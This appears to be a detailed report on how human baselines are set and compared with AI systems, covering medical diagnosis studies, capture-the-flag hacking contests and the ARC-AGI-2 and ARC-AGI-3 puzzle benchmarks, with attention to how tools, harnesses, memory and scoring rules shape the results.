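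The orchestrator raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and the weaker models gained most. *GraphDx* (2026) reports less favorable results from running the orchestrator on other data as a competitor to its own method. The orchestrator did well with DeepSeek-V3, though at high cost, but its score fell from 8.05 to 5.38 with the smaller Llama 3.3. On real hospital records, it cost $1,497 with DeepSeek-V3, compared with $340 for the new method. These results come from the developers of a competing method, but they suggest that the orchestrator's savings depend on the model and the cases.

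### What search would have added

Nori and colleagues barred the doctors from using outside help because the original cases are online, so a doctor could have found the answer with a search. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own abilities, and search engines now show AI-written summaries. King and Nori called the result "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

An earlier Google study, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), measured how much search helps doctors diagnose cases from the same journal series. Two of its 20 US internists read each of the 302 cases. Each doctor first listed up to ten possible diagnoses without help. Then one revised their list with search engines and reference works, and the other could also use a medical version of Google's PaLM 2.

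| | Correct diagnosis listed first | Correct diagnosis in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors after using search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Doctors after using the model | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| Model alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

With search, doctors narrowed the model's lead on the first diagnosis from 13 points to 5, but some of that gain may have other causes. The first row combines the doctors who later used search with those who didn't, and the search group had started ahead, with the correct diagnosis in 37% of their lists compared with 29%. They also had about seven more minutes with each case while revising their lists, and a search could have turned up the published case itself.

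If search had helped Microsoft's doctors in the same proportion, their average would have risen from 20% to about 30%, still well below GPT-4o's 49.3%. So the ban on search probably widened the gap between the doctors and the models, but the models would still have been ahead without it.

The choice of doctors may matter more. Microsoft recruited 17 primary care physicians and 4 hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, but the cases often need a specialist. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a hospital team, but they tested only individual generalists.

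### Doctors with their usual references

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US doctors, 26 fully trained and 24 in training, to two groups. Both groups could use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and one group could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so neither a search nor GPT-4's training data could supply the answers.

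Doctors with only their usual resources had a median score of 74%, and those who also had GPT-4 scored 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors with only their usual resources, but the uncertainty range was 2 to 30 points because GPT-4 had answered only six cases, three times each.

The scoring may have helped GPT-4, which can write out every part of an answer in seconds. Participants earned points for each plausible diagnosis, for findings that supported or opposed it, and for suggested next steps, so a doctor who named the right disease but ran out of time to fill in the rest would lose points.

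The two GPT-4 results also show how much performance depends on who is using the model. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds. The doctors wrote their own, and 16 of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used such a chatbot less than once a month, if at all. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the trial did not test this or any other explanation. It adds that the two-point difference between the groups of doctors (confidence interval −4 to 8) rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

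The 2026 revision of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer study with a stronger model that did find a benefit. In it, 101 US doctors wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor did two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. Plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI, but doctors with AI help still scored below the leading models alone. When doctors used the assistant, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average and often left out its good recommendations. Plans that included all of its recommendations would have outscored both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it.

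Wu and colleagues' grading software marked a step as missing if a plan only implied it, so thorough lists scored well. Their paper also reports that 66% of American physicians now use language models, so a baseline that lets doctors search but forbids AI leaves out a tool many of them use at work.

Doctors also have to do more than reach a correct diagnosis. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), which has 333 simulated assessments, Claude Opus 5 made the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met every requirement, such as asking the necessary questions and ordering the required tests, in only 29.4%.

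### Hacking contests, where people keep their tools

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams search deliberately vulnerable software for hidden strings of text called flags. Contestants use their own computers and software, so the people compete in something close to their normal working conditions. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov added an AI category to two such contests, which they describe in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025). The best AI team was the same in both.

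| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved at least one problem | 158 | 3,994 |
| Best AI team's rank | 20th | 859th |
| Rank as a share of registered teams | Top 5% | Top 11% |
| Rank as a share of teams that solved something | Top 13% | Top 22% |

The AI team in the first contest placed in the top 5% counting teams that signed up but solved nothing, or in the top 13% excluding them.

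The choice of problems also affected the results. The organizers limited the first contest to two types of problem that a program could solve without connecting to other machines, and set the difficulty so that their own AI agent would solve about half. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 problems, so their ranking depended mostly on speed. Cyber Apocalypse had a wider mix of 62 problems, and the best AI agent solved 20. Petrov and Volkov's own harnesses could not interact with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the problems required, and their agents ranked no higher than 2,496th.

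A team's rank also depends on when it is measured. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the developers' account of the best AI team in AI vs. Humans, puts the team sixth overall during the first three hours. The developers then paused their system, and it finished the 48-hour contest in 20th place. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), by the same developers, reports that their system led another 2025 contest, on industrial control systems, after eight hours, but describes it as a top-ten finisher overall.

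One AI team spent about 500 hours building its harness and another spent 17 hours, yet both solved 19 problems in the first contest. The human entrants ranged from casual players to professionals, some of them on internationally ranked teams, so a percentile among all entrants is hard to translate into a level of skill.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares AI agents with a stronger group, the ten best human teams in a cybersecurity contest. It combined four harnesses with three models. The best pairing, a proprietary harness with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points and would have placed second. It took about a fifth of the human teams' running time and cost $95.32 in model fees. The same harness with Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, scored 1,100 points.

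### A checklist for fair comparisons

*STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for testers to give details of the participants and their resources, and to justify any difference between the statistics used for the people and the model, such as an average for one and a best score for the other. If there is no human baseline, testers should explain why and offer another point of reference. The medical studies and hacking contests suggest six conditions that testers should match for the people and the model, or at least report.

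| Condition | What to report for people and AI systems | Effect in these comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, references, software, colleagues, harness | With search, doctors put the right diagnosis first in 24.3% of cases, up from 15.9% |
| Time | Time limits, and when the testers recorded the ranking | The same AI team was sixth in the first three hours and 20th at the end |
| Attempts | Number of runs, any voting, practice beforehand | Microsoft's 85.5% combines several panels, while each doctor worked alone |
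| Money | Cost of running and developing the system, and of any tests ordered | Plain o3 spent 2.6 times as much on medical tests as the doctors |
| Expertise | Qualifications, recruitment, fit with the task | Generalists worked on cases that often need specialists |
| Incentives | Pay, prizes and instructions | Microsoft asked doctors to finish as many cases as possible, while Goh and colleagues asked them to put quality first |

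Microsoft could have matched the number of attempts using data it already had. The doctors in its study produced 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, almost 14 per case, so the team could have scored the most common answer for each case and compared it with the combined panels. Preparation is harder to match, because the team developed the orchestrator on the other 248 cases, where it could check the answers, while the doctors never learned whether their diagnoses were right.

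The pay and instructions could matter as much as the tools. Goh and colleagues offered doctors up to $200 for an hour's work, and the doctors spent about nine minutes on each case. In the Microsoft study by Nori and colleagues, doctors had no time limit but spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case, which is short for cases that had challenged experts. Doctors paid for correct diagnoses might have asked more questions and ordered more tests, and in the Microsoft study, doctors who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate.

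### Should people be tested without tools?

Testing people without tools measures what they can do on their own. Search engines and reference works change from year to year, so scores that depend on them are hard to compare over time. If the tools include AI, the human baseline partly measures another AI system. The people who set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, also had no scratch pads or code. Testing without tools can be realistic for some purposes, such as judging whether an AI system would help a doctor in a remote clinic with few resources.

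Few doctors work without their usual tools, so beating them under these conditions is weak evidence that a system would outperform them at work. Taking away reference works also affects doctors more than a model, which absorbed a great deal of medical text in training and can use it without looking anything up. A ban isn't the only way to keep doctors from finding the answers online. Goh and colleagues used unpublished cases and let the doctors search freely.

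Comparing the doctors in Microsoft's study with plain o3 is fairer than comparing them with the orchestrator, because plain o3, like the doctors, had only the gatekeeper and its existing knowledge. The orchestrator added a checklist and a devil's advocate, and its budgeted version received estimated prices and could cancel tests before being charged for them. Doctors with similar support would have references, a price list and colleagues to consult. McDuff and colleagues' results suggest that references alone might bring the doctors to about 30% accuracy. The effect of specialist colleagues is unknown, because all four medical studies that tested doctors recruited generalists.

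## ARC-AGI-2: harnesses around existing models pass the average human score

The doctors' scores depended on which doctors the researchers recruited and what resources they allowed. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, has better human data because more than 400 members of the public worked on it under the same conditions. Even so, its published human scores range from 60% to 100%, so the date when AI passed people depends on which score is used.

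On February 3, 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation behind the test, reported that a harness built by independent researcher Johan Land scored 72.9%. The best single model on the foundation's leaderboard had scored 54.2%. Nine days later, an upgraded version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%.

### The puzzles

Each task shows pairs of colored grids, usually two to five. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and has at most two attempts to produce the second with every cell correct. In one task, the solver has to pick out shapes and stack them at one side of the grid, depending on the color of their outlines. The puzzles need no language or factual knowledge.

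ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* describes 1,000 public training tasks, a public evaluation set of 120 tasks, and a semi-private set of 120 others, which the leaderboard uses. The last set is semi-private because ARC Prize does not publish it but has to send it to the companies whose models it tests.

ARC-AGI-2 replaced an easier version, on which a preview of OpenAI's o3 passed the nominal human baseline in late 2024. The preview's best score, 88%, cost an estimated $20,000 per task in computation. The released o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, treat scores below 5% as noise.

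### Five human scores

Chollet and colleagues had 407 people solve candidate puzzles at computers in a conference room. Participants earned $115 to $150 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. The table lists the average scores from these sessions and the first system to pass each one on the semi-private set.

| Human score | What it measures | First AI system above it |
|---|---|---|
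| 60% | Average person, in the figures published at the test's launch | Land's system |
| 62% | Successful attempts at all candidate puzzles, including discarded ones | Land's system |
| 66% | Successful attempts, counted by test grid | Land's system |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged task by task | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded |
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved | None of the systems described here |

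The 75% probably includes the training tasks, where Chollet and colleagues put the puzzles that most people found easy. If so, it overstates how well people do on the semi-private set. The paper's chart of solvers per task suggests that about 4.8 people solved each semi-private task. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the paper, says that nine or ten people attempted each task on average, which implies a success rate of about 50%. But the paper's totals give only about seven attempts per test grid, which would imply about 66%. The paper excludes anyone who looked at a puzzle for five seconds or less, which may explain part of the difference.

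The 100% human score means that at least two people solved each task, not that anyone solved every task. ARC Prize kept only the tasks that at least two people had solved, so the score is 100% by construction. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* attributes it to high-scoring people, but a group whose average member scores 50% can score close to 100% by this measure. If nine people each had a 50% chance of solving a task, at least two of them would solve it 98% of the time.

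The averages may also understate what people can do. Participants had a fixed session and earned $5 per solved task, so skipping a hard puzzle earned them more than persisting, and the median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes. The 60% average comes from paid volunteers working quickly, but it is still a reasonable baseline for an average person.

### Proposing a rule, checking it and revising it

In its review of the year, ARC Prize (2025) called the main advance on its puzzles the refinement loop. A typical version works as follows:

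1. The model studies the example pairs and writes a candidate rule, often as a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the known outputs.
3. If they differ, the model sees the mismatch and revises the program.
4. When the program reproduces every example, the software runs it on the test grid and submits the result.

Suppose the examples show colored squares falling to the bottom of the grid. A first program might move every square to the bottom row, but if two squares share a column, one overwrites the other. Comparing the program's output with the example shows that a square is missing, and the next program stacks squares that share a column. The examples give the correct outputs to check against, whereas the loop that Huang and Yang built for olympiad proofs had to rely on a model to judge each proof.

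Two verified harnesses had reached 26.0% and 29.4% by September 2025, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Eric Pang's builds up a library of Python programs, while Jeremy Berman's revises instructions written in plain English.

Poetiq, an AI company, announced a stronger result on November 20, 2025, two days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize later verified that Poetiq's harness raised the model's score on the semi-private set from 31% to 54%, and its cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. Google's own Deep Think mode scored lower and cost more, at 45% and $77.16 per task, according to BD TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025).

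Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 37.6% on its own. The loop therefore does not seem to depend on one company's model. However, ARC Prize notes that the harnesses it has seen so far are specific to one kind of task.

### Land's 29 candidates and three judges

A program can reproduce every example and still be wrong, because several rules may fit the same few pairs. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing downward, and the test grid adds walls that block it. A rule that ignores walls fits the examples but gives the wrong answer on the test.

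In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) found that making models revise earlier attempts tended to lock them into their first idea. So his system collects up to 29 independent answers and chooses among them. Eight come from models that read the grids as text, ten from models that see them as an image, and eleven from models that write programs.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produces 21 of the 29 answers, Gemini 3 produces seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. If the first eight agree strongly, the system skips the rest to save money. In Land's run on the 167 test grids of the public evaluation set, it stopped early on 37 grids and got 36 of them right.

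Text, images and programs helped with different puzzles. On a task that requires finding a small region and enlarging it, seven of the ten image answers were correct, compared with one of the eight text answers and none of the eleven programs. Only programs solved another task, which involves tracing a boundary. Among the 130 test grids for which the system produced all 29 answers, two had a correct answer only from text, six only from images and seven only from programs.

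Land deliberately distorted the images slightly. Exact images did worse, possibly because the models went back to reading them cell by cell. Prompts that told the models how to reason also did worse on the hardest tasks, but he gives no controlled figures for either finding.

Three copies of GPT-5.2 then act as judges. Each receives all the answers with their full reasoning, including any program drafts and test results, in a single prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens (pieces of text). Each judge gives two points to its first choice and one point to its second, and the two grids with the most points become the two permitted guesses.

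The judges' choices solved 127 of the 167 public test grids, and a grid that one judge assembled from several flawed answers added one more. Submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120. On one puzzle, twelve of the candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges still picked the single correct one. The candidates disagreed only about what happens at the edge of the grid, so the judges used the two guesses to cover both possibilities. The judges accounted for only 13% of the cost.

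They failed on 17 grids for which at least one candidate was right, including the water puzzle, where they rejected the few answers that accounted for the walls, treating them as outliers. At least one candidate was correct for 144 of the 167 grids (86%). That figure is the closer equivalent of the human panel's 100%, since both count a puzzle as solved if any member of the group solved it. The average person's score is better compared with the 76% that Land's system scored on this set after choosing its two guesses.

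The system changed no model's weights, so it counts as elicitation, but it combines models from three companies. Land did not test it with any of them removed, so its score above the 60% baseline can be credited only to the combination, though GPT-5.2 did most of the work.

### How long the lead lasted

The table lists scores on the semi-private set in the order they became public. The GPT-5.2 figures also appear in *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

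| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $30.57 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 alone, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro alone | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 3, 2026 | Land's system, mainly GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 69.2% | $3.47 |
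| February 12, 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 84.6% | – |
| Later in February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 77.1% | $0.96 |

Poetiq's lead over single models lasted three weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The ordinary version of GPT-5.2 came within about one task of Poetiq's score for a sixteenth of the price. With only 120 tasks, that difference is too small to rank the systems, so the three near 54% were effectively tied.

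Land submitted his system on December 15, and ARC Prize announced the result seven weeks later. Deep Think passed his score eight weeks after the submission, but only nine days after the announcement. Claude Opus 4.6, a single model, had already passed the 60% baseline two days after a verified score for Land's system became public.

It is less clear that Deep Think counts as a single model, because it uses much more computation per question than an ordinary Gemini model. On one puzzle from the older test, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and the original Deep Think used 138,000. *Gemini Takes the Lead* calls the upgraded system Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, which suggests that it ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, Deep Think added 7.5 points to its underlying model's score, while Poetiq's harness had added 23 points to the score of the weaker Gemini 3 Pro.

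The leads were expensive. Over the 120 semi-private tasks, Poetiq's harness solved about 28 more than Gemini 3 Pro alone and cost about $3,600 more, or roughly $130 per extra task solved. Land's system solved about 24 more than GPT-5.2 alone and cost about $4,500 more, or roughly $185 per extra task. ARC Prize puts the human cost at $17 per task, based on what it paid participants. Gemini 3.1 Pro later outscored Land's system at about a fortieth of the cost.

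Land's official run probably cost more than it had to. His run on the public set cost $19.69 per task, about half as much, and he blames most of the difference on failures in OpenAI's service during the official run. The official run also used a privacy mode that stopped the models from executing code while they worked, so they had to write each program in one go, which may have lowered the score.

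Gemini 3.1 Pro's improvement seems to have come from a better model rather than longer reasoning, since it used about as many tokens as its predecessor on a separate group of tests. It is unknown whether training on harness outputs contributed, but in December 2025 ARC Prize expected developers to build this kind of refinement into their own systems.

Developers can also move a harness to the newer model. Poetiq did so with GPT-5.2 and reported 75%, while GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% on the semi-private set. The comparisons in the table therefore measure how long a particular combination of harness and model stayed ahead, and do not show that harnesses stopped helping once the next model came out.

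### Scores on the public set

Poetiq measured that 75% on the public evaluation set, and ARC Prize never verified it. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* presented it as the first score above the human average of 60%. If that score is valid, a harness passed the human average before Land's result became public.

The semi-private scores are more reliable than the public ones. The public tasks and their answers are online, so they carry the same risks of leakage and overfitting as the medical questions. Land tuned his system on the public set, where it scored 76.1%, about three points higher than in the official run. The lack of code execution may account for some of this small gap.

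An April 2026 entry on the community leaderboard lists a higher score, 92.5%, for a harness that the company Noemon built around Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is harder to compare with other results. The score is self-reported, and the entry labels the tasks as public training tasks, which are easier on average and not matched to the semi-private set.

Hiding the tasks does not fully remove the problem. ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that contained only grids of numbers and did not mention the puzzles or their colors. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct color code for these puzzles. ARC Prize concluded that the training data contained many of these puzzles and that this was probably helping models on the hidden tasks too, though it could not tell by how much. Any such help would raise the scores of single models and of the harnesses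 built on them, whereas the people in the conference room had only a short tutorial.

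## ARC-AGI-3: the same models with different harnesses

Harnesses raised models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 by about 20 points. They have made a much larger difference on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, scored 13.3% on the public part of the test in ARC Prize's own harness and 96.7% in a harness that had it write and test a program of each puzzle. In September, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same hidden puzzles.

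The weights were the same in each pair, so the score gaps come from what the harness let the model remember and whether it could run code. Researchers disagree about which of the two scores to compare with human scores.

### The games and the people who played them

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small computer games. According to ARC Prize's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private, for use in a competition. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key, clicking a cell or undoing the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help.

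Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes the game FT09, in which the player has to work out that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbors must match a reference color and which must differ from it. Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules the player has learned.

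ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a testing center in San Francisco. Players received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and at most 30 minutes to complete it. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them had finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how it selected them, as it did for ARC-AGI-2.

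Individual players did less well. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for each public game. All ten people who tried R11L finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished BP35. Across the 25 games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, and it depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that an AI system completes, the score is

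level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an AI system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Because the score is the square of the ratio of human to AI actions, a system that tries everything until something works scores almost nothing. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, when it could score at most 4% on that level.

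The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's current documentation caps the level score itself at 1.15, and *VISTA* (2026), which introduces another harness for these games, describes the official scorer the same way. Under the current rule, a system reaches the cap by finishing a level with a human baseline of 100 actions in 93.

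Later levels count for more. The first level of a game has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and takes twice as many actions on the fifth. Its game score is

(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 75%

If it never finishes the fifth level, it cannot score more than 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%, however well it plays the others. A level score above 100% can make up for a weaker level, but a game's score cannot exceed 100%. The final score is the average over all games.

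Scoring counts only the actions a model takes in the game, so the model can reason for an hour, run code or simulate thousands of moves without lowering its score. Many of the harnesses benefit from this because they move trial and error out of the game and into a computer program.

### Two human baselines

The human baseline for a level is the number of actions taken by the upper-median player among those who finished it, which is the third-best player if four or five finished. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but changed this in April 2026 because one lucky run could set the baseline. It raised the cap from 100% to 115% at the same time. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a point.

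Each level's baseline excludes people who got stuck on it, so a score of 100% represents a typical player among those who succeeded rather than among everyone who tried. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official play records that the average tester scored 48%. That is plausible, since fewer than half of the attempts on public games succeeded, but the records ARC Prize has released cover only those games. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for the hidden ones.

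The two human baselines are about 48% for the average tester and 100% for the typical successful player. The second is also the highest possible score, so finding out whether a system beat it requires comparing the numbers of actions.

In ARC Prize's first published results, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, far below both baselines.

### Two settings that tripled a score

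By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard, up from 0.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. These results puzzled OpenAI because GPT-5.6 Sol had done well at commercial video games, including Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers looked at the records of play and found that the model spent a long time on every move and made little progress. They traced much of this to two features of the official harness.

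- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.
- When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model also lost the record of its early moves.

OpenAI's own products instead keep the reasoning, and when a conversation grows too long, the model summarizes it and continues from the summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction. When the researchers reran the public games with both settings turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first.

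The gain required no new training and no advice about the games. The company had an interest in a higher score and reported only the combined effect of the two settings. The mechanism is plausible, though, since a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking one move ago. The 38.3% score is still about 10 points below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that the official scores use a standard setup, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked some features.

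### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing its model's memory. For Astra, these features keep the private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

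| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

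In the Provider Adapter harness, the effort setting made almost no difference. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 34 points higher there than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-5.6 Sol's results probably applies here too, since a model that keeps its reasoning does not have to reinterpret the game on every move.

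At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the stricter human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people, even on games they could finish.

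ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, if it covered all 55 semi-private games.

News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the improvement between the models because the scores come from different harnesses. The technology news site TNW points this out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits to having made the comparison itself. In the Standard harness, the improvement is still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that the model is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

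### PRO-LONG: a complete record that the model can search

Neither of ARC Prize's harnesses lets a model run code. Researchers outside the AI companies have built harnesses that do, usually on top of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex (which shares its name with the older Codex model). Coding agents let a model read and write files and run the code it writes.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Duke University that adds very little to a coding agent. After every move, the harness appends an entry to a text file. Each entry gives the action number, the level, the score, the model's plan, the action it took and the resulting board. The harness never summarizes or deletes anything. To look up past events, the model searches the file or writes a short program to analyze it. In one case, the model wrote a simulator of the game, replayed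 all of its recorded actions there and compared the predicted boards with the real ones, which led it to correct one of its rules.

The file can grow past 320,000 lines, but the model reads only a small part of it on any turn. The prompt is about 30 lines long and contains no strategies for particular games.

Fox and colleagues compared this harness with the same coding agent, which could still write its own notes but did not have the log. On the public games, the log raised scores by an average of 18 points across three models. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. The gain was largest in games where the current board does not show everything the player needs to know. In M0R0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% on all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

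Three further tests show where the gain comes from.

| GPT-5.5 on the public games | Score |
|---|---|
| Log, with tools for reading files only | 23.1% |
| The same, with text search | 27.2% |
| The same, with Python | 38.3% |
| The same, with tools for writing and editing files | 41.2% |
| Log and all tools, but all other files deleted on every turn | 40.7% |
| Log and all tools, with the model's working memory cut to about a quarter | 44.3% |

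A log that the model could only read did not help, since the agent with all its tools but no log scored 24.0%. Most of the benefit appeared when the model could analyze the log with programs. Deleting the model's own notes made little difference because the log contained everything in them. Cutting its working memory did not lower the score, and the small rise could be due to chance.

Results varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2%, but scored 60.1% when counting the best of five runs on each game. People got only one attempt, so their scores are better compared with GPT-5.5's average, which is below the average tester's estimated 48%. Claude Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model, averaged 94.6% with up to 2,000 actions per game instead of 500, or 97.4% when counting the better of two runs on the games that the team repeated.

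### Schema: a program of the game

In PRO-LONG, the model sometimes decided to write a simulator. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built their harness around that idea. The model works in a loop of four steps:

1. It writes a program that predicts what the next board will look like after any action.
2. The harness replays every move so far through the program and reports each prediction that was wrong, and the model revises the program.
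3. The model sets a goal, such as finishing the level or reaching a position where it can test an uncertain rule. A search procedure looks for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal inside the program, which costs no actions in the game.
4. The harness plays the chosen moves one at a time and compares each new board with the prediction. At the first difference, it cancels the remaining moves and shows the model what happened.

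In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that must match a target. At one point the model's program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness stopped, and the model learned that it had missed a rule about color.

The table shows the scores on the public games for three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Coding agent | Schema |
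|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In ARC Prize's basic harness, the same four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. With Schema, Fable 5 finished all 25 games, each in fewer actions than the human baseline, and used 57% as many actions overall. Fox and colleagues report that an earlier release of Schema kept the better of up to two attempts at each game, which people could not do. They also report that the runs it kept with Claude models cost $6,447, while PRO-LONG scored 97.4% for $1,750.

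Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of the harness matter by removing them one at a time and running Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | Score on the ten games |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without replaying past moves to check the program | 62.3% |
| Without the search for a plan | 59.2% |
| With the rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
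| Without checking each move against the prediction | 52.4% |

Checking each move had the largest effect. Without it, the model kept following plans that had already gone wrong, and 58% of its actions in the ten games came after a failed prediction. In one level of LS20, it assumed that it could use a refueling station twice, played on for 42 actions after the first failed prediction and ran out of energy. In a later level, the version without search worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions instead of 65, even though the model's program predicted all 252 recorded moves correctly. Results vary enough between runs that the order of the middle rows may be due to chance, but every version missing a component scored at least 10 points lower than the full version.

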